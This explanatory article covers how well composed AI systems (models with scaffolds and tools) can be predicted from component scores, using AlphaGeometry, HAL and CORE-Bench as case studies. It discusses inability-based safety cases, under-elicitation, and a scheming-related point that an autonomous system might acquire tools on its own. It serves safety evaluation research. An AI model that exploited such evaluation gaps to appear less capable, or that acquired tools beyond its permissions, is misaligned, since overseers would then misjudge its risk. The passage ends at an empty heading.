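# Predicting the capability of composed AI systems from evaluations of their components

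## What a composed AI system is and what it would mean to predict it

A composed AI system combines a language model with at least one other part, such as a second model, a tool like a search engine, or the software that prepares the model's instructions and carries out the actions it proposes. Coding assistants, research agents and agents that operate a web browser are all composed systems. Predicting such a system from its components means estimating how well the whole will perform before anyone runs it, using results for the parts or for other combinations of them.

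Developers want such predictions partly because running every combination is expensive. Safety is a more pressing reason. A developer may test a model with a handful of tools, find that it can't do something dangerous, and release it to people who will connect it to different software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, notes that a strong score on a reasoning task does not establish reliable planning or tool use, but that several moderate abilities may be enough for effective action once a suitable workflow combines them.

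### One agent, taken apart

Codex CLI is OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a programmer's own computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows it through a small job, in which a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that describes the project to newcomers.

Codex builds a much longer text, called the prompt, around that request and sends it to the model. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of available tools with the format for calling each, a note on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, the current folder, and finally the user's sentence. From this prompt, the model generates some reasoning and a request to run a command that prints the README. The model can't run anything itself, so Codex runs the command, appends the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The cycle can repeat hundreds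 of times. It ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request, in this case a report that it has added the diagram.

The model is the part that turns a prompt into new text. A tool is a program the model can call. In Codex, the tools are the command line, a web search, a planning list, and whatever else the user has connected. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it prompts, tools, memory, retries and a stopping rule. It can also change what the model reads. When a conversation grows too long for the model to read at once, for instance, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. If that version leaves out an important detail, the system could fail a task that the model could otherwise have finished.

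Many engineers call the scaffold a harness. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a model plus a harness with six functions: observation, context, control, action, state, and verification. They put tool calling mainly under action, inside the harness. Treating tools separately is more useful for prediction, because a tester can remove a tool such as web search without changing the rest of the loop.

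A configuration is one exact combination of model version, scaffold version, tools, settings and budget. Exactness matters because two hosting companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). Changing one part can also change another. Codex comes with instructions written for particular models, so a user who changes the model also changes part of the prompt.

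The number of configurations grows quickly as options are added. With the prompt held fixed, four scaffolds, three levels of reasoning effort and ten optional tools, each present or absent, make 4 × 3 × 2¹⁰ = 12,288 configurations of a single model. Any score for an agent applies to only one of these configurations. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model working together.

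### The inability argument

The gap between one configuration and thousands matters most when someone argues that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful task, and supports this with tests in which it failed. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) requires the claim of inability to hold in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a sample claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". When *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) came out, developers were relying primarily on inability to argue that their systems could not cause catastrophic harm.

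Clymer and colleagues lay out the usual steps. A red team (testers who play the attacker) lists the ways someone could use the model to do harm. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that any model capable of the real harm should also be able to do. The model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, or further training, on examples of how to do them. The developer must also argue that the model will keep failing while it is in use, and that the red team is roughly as good as real attackers at finding strategies.

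A single success in one configuration is enough to show that a model has an ability. Showing that it lacks the ability is harder, because the claim has to hold for every configuration a user could assemble. Tests cover only a few of these, so the developer also needs an argument that the results extend to the rest.

Meeting that burden depends partly on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance in a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses the word a little more loosely, saying that elicitation should aim at the level relevant to what the evaluator wants to measure, which is not always the upper bound. For an inability argument, that level is high. METR (2024), an organisation that tests frontier models, advised evaluators to supply the best available scaffold and tools, but described its recommendations as reasoned guesses.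 The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as asking that elicitation match both the capabilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use, with scaffolds and tools among the examples of what to adapt.

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote out a full inability argument for cyberattacks, including an explicit claim that the testers had not under-elicited the model. Under their most demanding standard, evaluators revise prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until, ideally, no known approach would predictably yield a large improvement. They acknowledge that this can miss improvements evaluators don't know about, since some actors have reasons to keep theirs to themselves. They also warn that because abilities interact,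 adding up scores within or between sets of tasks may not represent what a model can do in the world.

Clymer and colleagues say that a red team will probably not find the best scaffold for a given task, so the developer should show a margin of safety, a wide gap between what the model managed and what would be dangerous. Alternatively, the developer can watch for better scaffolds and withdraw the model if one appears, but this works only while no one else has the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. If anyone can download the model, the test would have to represent all future users, and *When does capability elicitation bound risk* doubts that a developer can build a test adversary that represents the whole machine learning research community. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* raises another difficulty, which is that a sufficiently autonomous system might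 acquire a missing tool by itself.

A developer who sets a margin of safety is already making a prediction about composition, namely that no better scaffold or extra tool will raise capability by more than the margin. Whether the margin is wide enough depends on how the gains from scaffolds and tools combine.

### From parts to wholes

The simplest case is a task made of steps that must all succeed. The task's success rate is then the product of the steps' success rates. Ten steps at 90% each give a task success rate of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, while ten steps at 99% give 90%, so a nine-point difference on each step makes a 55-point difference on the task.

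A scaffold can produce that jump without any change to the model. Suppose it detects every failed step and retries it once, with the second attempt independent of the first. Both attempts fail only 1% of the time, so each step's success rate rises from 90% to 99%. The retry rule cannot do any of the steps itself, but it raises the success rate on the whole task from 35% to 90%.

Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the system's exact success rate if each rate is measured given that all the earlier steps succeeded. Rates measured separately only narrow it to a range, which can be wide. If ten steps each succeed on 90% of tasks, the system could succeed on as many as 90% of them, when every step fails on the same tasks, or on none, when each step fails on a different tenth.

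When a system's parts are alternatives, only one of them needs to succeed. Two solvers that each answer 60% of questions correctly will together cover 84% if their errors are independent, since both fail on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. They will cover 60% if they succeed on exactly the same questions, and 100% if each covers everything the other misses. The two scores alone therefore don't determine coverage, which depends on the co-failure rate, the share of questions that every model in the pool gets wrong.

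A system scores the full union of 84% only if it picks the correct answer whenever either solver produces one. If it picks between the two answers at random, it drops back to 60%. A pair of solvers might also exceed the union if one passes partial work to the other, which may let them answer a question that neither could answer alone.

The same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts by one agent. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of trials succeeds on all three of three trials about 42% of the time. By the union rule, it succeeds on at least one of the three about 98% of the time. The average can mislead here too. An agent that scores 50% because it has a 50% chance on every task gains 25 percentage points from a second try, but one that always solves the same half of the tasks gains nothing.

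Many components fit neither pattern. A scaffold has no score without a model, so there is nothing to multiply or unite. Testers can instead measure a component's effect, the change in a system's score when they put the component in. The natural guess is that effects add, which they could do in percentage points or on the logit scale. The logit is the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p/(1−p)), and it does not compress effects near 0% and 100%.

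If a system succeeds on 2% of tasks, and a better model and a better scaffold would each raise its log-odds of success by 2 (2 logits), then each improvement would multiply its odds of success by e², or about 7.4.

| Configuration | Logit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, original scaffold | −3.9 | 2% |
| Better model only | −1.9 | 13% |
| Better scaffold only | −1.9 | 13% |
| Both | 0.1 | 53% |

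Either upgrade alone adds about 11 points, so adding the point gains predicts roughly 24% for the two together, but the system reaches 53%. The gain is super-additive in points, meaning it exceeds the sum of the separate gains. In logits the two gains add exactly, so no special interaction between the new model and the new scaffold is needed to explain the result. From a starting score of 50%, the same upgrades would give 88% with one and 98% with both. The combined gain is then smaller than the sum of the separate gains, which would predict an impossible 126%.

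None of this makes the logit scale correct. Only experiments can show whether the effects of real components add in logits, in percentage points or in neither. But an inability argument relies on low success rates, where it is risky to assume that effects add in points. A system with a true success rate of 2% will score zero on a test of fifty independent tasks 36% of the time. A developer could see that zero and report that the model lacks the ability, when two upgrades could raise its success rate to 53%. Zeros are also hard to interpret because the logit of 0% is minus infinity and because, in Anthropic's experience, when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many trials, the cause is most often a broken task.

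The interaction is the part of a result that the separate average effects of the model and the scaffold do not explain. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes it by taking a configuration's score, subtracting the average for its model and the average for its scaffold, and adding back the overall average. The paper applies this formula to the share of runs that finish normally with a gradeable result, in percentage points. For the success rates in the table, the average effects predict 46% for the double upgrade, which leaves an interaction of 7 points. Adding the gains from the two single upgrades to the 2% starting point left a surprise of more than 28 points. Fitted additive models, which estimate an average effect for each model and each scaffold from many scores, leave residuals of the smaller kind. A modest interaction in a fitted additive model can therefore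 go with a large surprise for someone who had seen only the weak system and its single upgrades.

### Average, best and highest

A prediction that is good for one purpose can be useless for another. One purpose is to forecast the average score, or how well a typical untested configuration will do. Errors in either direction are tolerable here if they are small across many cases.

Only the order of the forecasts matters for choosing the best configuration. A forecast that is ten points too low for every configuration still identifies the best one, while a forecast with errors of one point may not if the top configurations are close. Both additive rules imply that the best scaffold for one model is the best for every model. Zhang and colleagues crossed four scaffolds with several models on six benchmarks and found that the scaffold rankings varied with the model and with the benchmark. To the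 extent that such reversals exceed chance variation, they are evidence against both rules, and changing the scale would not fix either rule.

The inability argument requires a bound on the highest score that any configuration could reach, including those nobody has built, rather than an average or a winner. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) distinguish this upper limit from average performance and note that only the average requires large samples. They gave an agent one long task, to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, and it succeeded at a cost of about $1,000 with one avoidable human intervention. One such run shows that the task is feasible but gives little information about how often attempts would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting success rates alongside such demonstrations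 where practical.

A failed test does not show that a better configuration is impossible, so testing can only establish a lower bound on a system's maximum capability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested models in a single scaffold, accordingly treats its results as a conservative lower bound on what larger computing budgets can achieve. An upper bound requires an assumption about untested configurations, and a forecast's low average error supports that assumption less than it seems to. For example, a forecast could be exactly right for 99 out of 100 configurations but predict 24% for the last one, which reaches 53%. Its average error would be about 0.3 percentage points, but a developer who relied on it to rule out anything above 30% would be wrong.

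## AlphaGeometry: a language model joined to a symbolic engine

AlphaGeometry, a program that proves theorems in plane geometry, joins a small language model to a symbolic engine, which derives new facts from given ones by fixed rules. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, tested it on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students. AlphaGeometry solved 25 and the engine alone solved 14. GPT-4, then a leading general language model, solved none when asked to write full proofs.

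### How the two parts take turns

An easy example is the theorem that a triangle with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C. Someone first translates the problem into a formal language, and then the engine starts deducing. One half of the engine applies if-then rules of geometry. The other half writes equalities between angles, ratios and distances as linear equations and solves them for new equalities. The halves alternate until neither produces anything new, which takes from a few seconds to a few minutes.

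The engine stalls here because its rules only relate points already in the diagram, and this proof needs another one. The language model reads the problem and writes one short instruction, "let D be the midpoint of BC", which is called an auxiliary construction. The engine resumes with the extra point, derives that BD equals DC, and finishes the proof. On harder problems, the two parts repeat this cycle, as in Problem 3 from 2015, which took three added points.

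In each of up to 16 rounds, the system keeps the model's 512 most promising sequences of constructions and runs the engine on them using a pool of 10,000 processors. A bad suggestion only wastes some computing time, because the engine has to derive the theorem before the system counts it as proved.

Trinh and colleagues also designed the two parts to work together. They ran the engine on random diagrams and extracted 100 million theorems with proofs. About 9 million of the proofs used a point that wasn't needed to state the theorem, and the model learned from these what a useful construction looks like.

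### What the separate scores predicted

Trinh and colleagues reported these results on the 30 problems:

| Solver | Solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing full proofs | 0 |
| Geometric rules only | 7 |
| Geometric rules with hand-written heuristics | 9 |
| Full engine (rules and algebra) | 14 |
| Full engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine with hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

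Suppose a forecaster in 2023 had known only that the engine solves 14 problems and a language model solves none. Multiplying the two success rates gives a forecast of zero. Treating the parts as alternatives gives 14, because the language model can't solve any problem the engine misses. Adding effects in points also gives 14. The logit rule can't use a score of zero, which is usually replaced with a small positive number. The language model alone then gets the same score as having neither component, so its estimated effect is zero and the forecast is again 14.

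The additive rules do better where every score is above zero. The table contains one such comparison, which tests the engine's algebra and the hand-written heuristics separately and together. With neither, the system solves 7 problems. The heuristics alone add 2 and the algebra alone adds 7, so the point rule predicts 16 with both. The logit rule predicts between 16 and 17, and the actual score was 18. A miss of one or two problems is only weak evidence against either rule, because there were only 30 problems and the four runs may not have had equal computing time.

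The language model's solo score of zero measures a different task from the one it performs inside AlphaGeometry. To write a full proof, a model must get every step right, but inside AlphaGeometry it only has to suggest a helpful point once in a great many tries, and the engine deduces the rest of the proof. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, tested this on the models in AlphaGeometry's successor. Those models could not write complete proofs alone either, although most of their individual steps were sound. Paired with an engine, they solved 26 problems that the engine could not solve alone. GPT-4 also had a solo score of zero, and it added one problem to the original engine's total. The engines and test sets differ, but identical solo scores cannot explain why the gains were so different.

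Scoring the model on its constructions instead would be a much better test, but it would require the engine, because a construction is useful only if the engine can finish the proof from there. Training the model on proofs made of pure deduction raised AlphaGeometry's score from 21 to 25, even though the model never performs deduction during the search. Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that good constructions depend on the details of the engine.

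Testing the language model and symbolic engine together can still mislead if the test uses too little search. AlphaGeometry2's models solved 2 of the 26 problems that need constructions when limited to one most-likely answer per problem and no search tree, but 9 with 32 varied samples. A tester who used only the first setting would have concluded that the language model contributes almost nothing.

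Ablation, which removes one piece at a time, has a similar weakness. AlphaGeometry solved 4 fewer problems without the first stage of its training and 2 fewer without the second, for a total of 6. Removing both stages should lose roughly 11, because the model would produce gibberish and the score should fall to about the engine's 14. The separate losses add up to less than this because each stage partly makes up for the absence of the other.

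### A proposer need not be clever

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, give a good reason not to credit the whole gain to the language model. They built a system with no neural network, using an engine about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's. The engine alone solved 15 of the 30 problems. When they added points at random and reran the engine, repeating this for thousands of attempts, it solved 25. Favouring points with special properties, such as places where three or more lines meet, raised the count to 28. They also found an error in one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs, which lowers AlphaGeometry's score to 24.

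The 30 problems are fairly easy for this purpose, so Duan and colleagues assembled 409 more, most of them harder. AlphaGeometry solved 177 on a single 64-core machine, with a narrower search than the original. Adding points at random solved 204 and the heuristics solved 263, with a roughly comparable number of engine runs. On the harder problems, the random method only matched AlphaGeometry, while the heuristics stayed ahead.

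So the gain came from pairing some source of new points with an engine that can check whether any of them leads to a proof. A random point generator proves nothing by itself, and no benchmark would flag it as a dangerous component. Trinh and colleagues recorded 18 solved problems for hand-written heuristics, after giving that baseline 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half per problem. That looked like a fair effort, but better heuristics and a faster engine later solved 28. An argument that systems without a language model could not go much beyond 18 would therefore have been wrong, because the baseline was under-elicited.

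### Coverage and synergy

Wu's method, a much older approach to geometry published in the 1970s, turns a diagram into polynomial equations in the coordinates of its points and checks whether the conclusion follows. Trinh and colleagues reported that it solved 10 of the 30 problems. When Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues translated the problems again for an existing geometry program, it solved 15 on a laptop, with a limit of five minutes each (*Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, 2024). Fourteen of those took under five seconds. Four of the 30 problems could not be entered because the program lacked the constructions they call for.

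They then ran Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine side by side, stopping as soon as either found a proof. This solved 21 problems. Running Wu's method alongside the full AlphaGeometry system solved 27, including two that AlphaGeometry had not solved on its own.

These gains differ in kind from AlphaGeometry's. Running two solvers side by side produces coverage, meaning that the pair solves every problem that at least one of them solves, and no others. Synergy here means solving problems that no part can solve alone. We can separate the two by comparing the combined system with its best part and with the union of its parts, which is the set of problems that at least one part solves. The gain from the best part to the union is coverage, and any gain beyond the union is synergy.

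| Combination | Best part | Union of parts | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's method beside the engine | 15 | 21 | 21 |
| Wu's method beside AlphaGeometry | 25 | 27 | 27 |
| Engine with GPT-4's constructions | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| Engine with AlphaGeometry's model | 14 | 14 | 25 |
| Duan and colleagues' engine with random points | 15 | 15 | 25 |

The fourth row assumes that AlphaGeometry's language model proves nothing alone, just as its successors' models proved nothing alone. More computing time for the engine wouldn't close the gap in that row, because the engine stops once it has deduced everything it can from the given points. The AlphaGeometry totals are the published ones, before the correction by Duan and colleagues.

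Coverage was quite predictable here. If Wu's method and the engine failed independently, they would together solve 22 of the 30 problems, and they actually solved 21. For Wu's method and AlphaGeometry, the same assumption gives 27 or 28, and they solved 27. This was partly luck, since methods that solve 15 and 14 problems could together solve anywhere from 15 to 29. It probably helped that one method uses algebra and the other uses geometric deduction. Two language models trained on much the same text might fail on the same problems far more often.

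A tester doesn't need to assume independence, because the lists of problems each solver solved are enough to compute the union exactly, without running the pair. But those lists don't show synergy. The engine and GPT-4 both failed all 11 problems that AlphaGeometry added, and nothing in the record of failures distinguished those problems from the five that remained unsolved.

### What happened next

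AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of 50 IMO geometry problems, against 27 for the original. The engine alone improved only from 14 to 16, even though it ran more than 300 times faster. That speed let the full system try far more constructions in the same time. Chervonyi and colleagues also improved the language model, widened the formal language and let parallel searches share proved facts, so speed accounts for only part of the extra 15 problems.

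At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaGeometry2 worked alongside AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a tool that checks every step of a formal proof by computer. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that together they scored 28 of 42 points. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Lean's library lacked so much basic geometry that AlphaProof's developers often couldn't state a geometry question in it, so they left those questions to AlphaGeometry2. Human experts translated the problems, so they were also a component of the combined system.

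A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a version of its Gemini model had scored 35 points, a gold medal, within the contest's time limit. It worked in ordinary language, without the translators or the symbolic engine. Scientific American reported that an experimental OpenAI model got the same score with no tools or internet access. Earlier in 2025, Chervonyi and colleagues had listed OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini reasoning model as solving none of 50 olympiad geometry problems. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to earn a perfect score, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026).

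Small models are catching up as well. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes an open model with 30 billion parameters that scored 21 points on the 2025 olympiad when it wrote out its answers directly, with full marks on the geometry problem. Extra rounds of search and self-correction raised its score to 35. It also solved a geometry problem from the 2026 US olympiad by expressing the whole diagram in complex numbers, so it did not need the search for auxiliary points that AlphaGeometry was built around.

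Strong models, then, can now do alone what took two parts in 2024, at least when a human grader reads the proofs. When a computer must accept the proofs, general models still do much better with a scaffold. *LEAP* (2026) uses one that sketches a proof, fills in the pieces and revises them after each error message from Lean. It reports that this raised the models' success rate on olympiad problems stated in Lean from under 10% to 70%. Specialised proving models had a success rate of 5%.

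*AutoformBench* (2026) tested how much this kind of success depends on Lean's feedback, using 72 problems in advanced mathematics. With all their tools, the agents solved between 36 and 45. Taking away an interactive Lean session made little difference because the agents could get the same feedback another way. When the testers removed every means of running Lean code, Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 1 problem and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 4. Removing tools only one at a time would not have shown how much the agents depended on that feedback.

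*MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest modern relative of AlphaGeometry, a system that combines a language model, Lean and computer algebra software. The model plans a geometric proof and hands selected steps to the algebra software, and Lean checks the result. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model, the system proved 73 of 231 statements. It proved 29 without the algebra software, and 19 without both the algebra software and the toolkit that turns geometry into polynomials. Replacing DeepSeek with GPT-5.6 Sol in the full system raised the total to 175, and the system showed that 45 of the remaining statements were false as written.

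Shen and colleagues ran their ablation only with DeepSeek, so their results don't show whether the stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, still needs the algebra software. It might do most of the algebra itself, or it might use the software better than DeepSeek does and gain even more from it. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* audited public accounts of AI solving open mathematical problems and found that they, too, often omit information needed to separate the model's contribution from that of its tools and surroundings.

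## How much tools, prompts and scaffolds add to a fixed model

AlphaGeometry's designers tested every version on the same 30 problems, so they could compare its parts by counting proofs. Scores on different tasks can't be compared this directly, because ten points on a maths test may take far more ability than ten points on a trivia quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as a common unit.

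### Gains measured in training compute

The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. If a model trained with compute C scores as well with the technique as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the gain is C′/C.

One of their conversions concerns verifiers, models that rate candidate answers to maths problems so that the system can submit the best one. Training a verifier on every step of a solution, instead of only the final answer, raised the score by about 8 points. With verifiers trained only on final answers, a model with roughly 200 times the compute of a smaller one scored 20 points higher, 72% against 52%. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, an 8-point gain is equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the compute. Small errors in the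 measured gain change this result considerably, since 4 points would convert to a factor of 3 and 12 points to a factor of 24.

More often they could only set a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

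The survey sorts techniques into five types:

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts and maths, none on translation |
| Prompting | Showing the model worked examples of step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on some maths tests |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through many attempts and learns from failures | Over 10 on a coding test |
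| Choosing among solutions | A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test |
| Data | Further training on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on harder maths |

Most of the techniques improved performance more than a 5-fold increase in training compute would, and many improved it more than a 20-fold increase would. Any further training they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The tool and data examples involved such training, so the model in them was not strictly fixed.

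Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took each gain from a separate paper, whose researchers had reason to pick benchmarks that favored their technique. When they rechecked step-by-step prompting on newer models, they found smaller gains. The measure is also undefined for many agent scaffolds, because a bare model can't browse the web or run code at any level of training compute, so C′ has no value. The LATS figure could be calculated only because bare models can attempt that coding test, and LATS used about 80 times as much computing per problem.

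They also could not say how the gains combine, because few papers reported results for techniques both separately and together. They suspected diminishing returns, since multiplying the gains, which is the natural guess, would soon give implausibly large products. Under that guess, two techniques that are each worth a factor of 5 are together worth 25. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, as in the verifier example, multiplying compute-equivalent gains is the same as adding points, which is the additive rule.

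AlphaCode is a system that writes programs for coding contests. Its developers added six techniques one after another, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. The fourth technique added nearly 4 percentage points, and the sixth slightly lowered the score. Each of these figures measures a technique's effect when added to the earlier ones, so the fourth might have done little alone, and the sixth might have helped if it had come first.

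### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing agent scaffolds with one another instead of with a bare model. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton University, makes this comparison. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 task attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. Some attempts used scaffolds built for a particular benchmark, and others used a generalist scaffold with the same tools and prompts on every benchmark.

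Specialised scaffolds usually outperformed the generalist one. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software problems, the specialised SWE-Agent did so in 11 of 12 comparisons. The size of the advantage was harder to predict. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), switching from SWE-Agent to the generalist lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%. Subtracting Claude's 34-point drop from GPT-5's SWE-Agent score would have predicted its generalist score exactly, while the logit rule would have given 17%. But subtracting 34 points would have been wrong for o4-mini, which lost nearly 48.

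On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

Some apparent scaffold gains are also spurious. The HAL team found that the prompt in a customer-service benchmark's official scaffold contained examples from the benchmark, and they discarded the scaffold's results.

In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used a later version of the HAL data with 18 models to test whether models or scaffolds explain more of the variation in accuracy. They first predicted each configuration's accuracy, in logits, from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost, which accounted for about 52% of the variation. Adding the scaffolds to this regression improved the fit more than adding the models did.

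That ranking is for accuracy at a given cost, not accuracy alone. Better models tend to be more expensive, so a regression that includes cost already attributes part of the difference between models to cost. Most of the scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark. Adjusting for the benchmark's average difficulty helps, but it can't fully separate a scaffold's effect from that of the tasks it was tested on. Accuracy at a given cost still matters to anyone paying for an agent. In the most extreme cases, Gundlach and colleagues found that a specialised scaffold reached the generalist's accuracy for about a hundredth of the price.

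Their analysis also shows that model rankings can depend on the scaffold, which matters when choosing a configuration. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research, two models kept their order after a change of scaffold only about 58% of the time, not much better than chance. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, the rankings mostly held.

### Three models in two scaffolds

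A cleaner way to separate the effects of models and scaffolds is to run every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, using Corral, their framework for testing agents on scientific work. They tested three models in two scaffolds across eight domains, such as identifying unknown chemicals and operating a microscope, in more than 25,000 runs. They kept the tools the same throughout.

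They attributed 41.4% of the explained variance to the models' reasoning ability, or 45.2% when they included knowledge, and only 1.5% to the scaffold. They concluded from this and other evidence that better scaffolds alone cannot fix the agents' scientific reasoning.

The 1.5% figure comes from comparing two very simple scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and its tool requests in one stream of text. In structured tool calling, it requests tools in a format that the model provider's software can process. Neither has a separate planner, a searchable memory or a way to repair malformed requests. Ríos-García and colleagues also tried a stronger intervention, giving agents the opening steps of a successful run. In the domains that required forming and testing hypotheses, this helped only once the agents had nearly the whole solution. That result supports their conclusion better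 than the 1.5% does, but they left most scaffold designs untested.

The small share also conceals a large difference between models. Averaging the published scores over the study's 17 sets of tasks gives this result:

| Model | ReAct | Structured tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 32% |

Changing the scaffold lowered two models' scores slightly and multiplied GPT-OSS-120B's by eight. On one set of tasks, placing molecules on a crystal surface, GPT-OSS-120B went from 0% to 100%, and it overtook GPT-4o in the overall average. The likely reason is formatting. Malformed responses affected 41% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs, compared with 0.5% of Claude's, and missing tags in ReAct's text format were a common fault. GPT-OSS-120B could evidently do much of the science, but in ReAct it often failed to make a valid request.

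Ríos-García and colleagues compared eight statistical models of their results, none of which has a term for particular pairings of language model and scaffold. The language model accounts for 77% of the variance of the six averages in the table, the scaffold for 5% and the pairing for 18%. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which tests agents on medical tasks, counts the pairing as part of the scaffold's share. That would make the scaffold's share 23% here.

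Using a more elaborate scaffold can matter more than changing the model, even in science. In *DeltaScience* (2026), moving a model called HY4 from the CodeBuddy scaffold to DSH raised its score by 11 points out of 100. Changing the model within a fixed scaffold changed the score by only 5 points in one case and 6 in another.

IBM's Exgentic project addresses a different weakness in HAL, which is that a specialised scaffold may work well on its own benchmark and little else. Exgentic's *Open Agent Leaderboard Data* covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in several general-purpose agents not tuned to the benchmarks. The six sets of tasks include software repair, web research and customer service. Exgentic's *Open Agent Leaderboard* scores each complete agent on both quality and cost, because the same model can give very different results in different agents. Results therefore depend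 on the scaffold even when it wasn't built for a particular benchmark.

### The jump on CORE-Bench

The best-documented single jump occurred on CORE-Bench Hard, a 45-task benchmark in HAL. Each task gives an agent the code and data behind a published scientific paper. The agent must install the software, run it and answer questions about the results.

In late 2025, the HAL team reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 42% of CORE-Bench tasks in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold, where the best score for any model was 51%. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it scored 78% under the same grading. The HAL team checked the results and described them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

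Carlini also found errors in the grading. The automatic grader had rejected some answers over tiny rounding differences, and some questions allowed more than one valid reading. The team corrected the grading of eight tasks and dropped a ninth, which had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online. The score rose to 95%, with two failures left.

Of the 53-point rise from 42% to 95%, about 36 points came from the new scaffold and 17 from the grading. This split assumes the scaffold changed before the grading, because the announcement gives no corrected score for CORE-Agent. The corrections could have added at most eight tasks to the 19 that Opus 4.5 solved in CORE-Agent, for a score of 61%, which would still leave Claude Code 34 points ahead.

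Extra spending doesn't explain Claude Code's lead either, since the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists a cost of $87 for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and $169 in CORE-Agent. The HAL team suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one.

Three other Claude models also ran in both scaffolds. Their results, in tasks solved out of 45 before the corrections, show how hard the jump would have been to predict:

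| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 | 21 | +6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 23 | 19 | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 28 | +8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 | 35 | +16 |

Suppose a forecaster had the first three rows and Opus 4.5's score in CORE-Agent. The average change for the other models is a little over 3 tasks, which gives a forecast of 22 for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. The logit rule also gives 22. The actual score was 35. Each Claude Code score comes from a single run, so chance could explain a few tasks of the difference, but probably not all 13.

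### Small shares and large jumps

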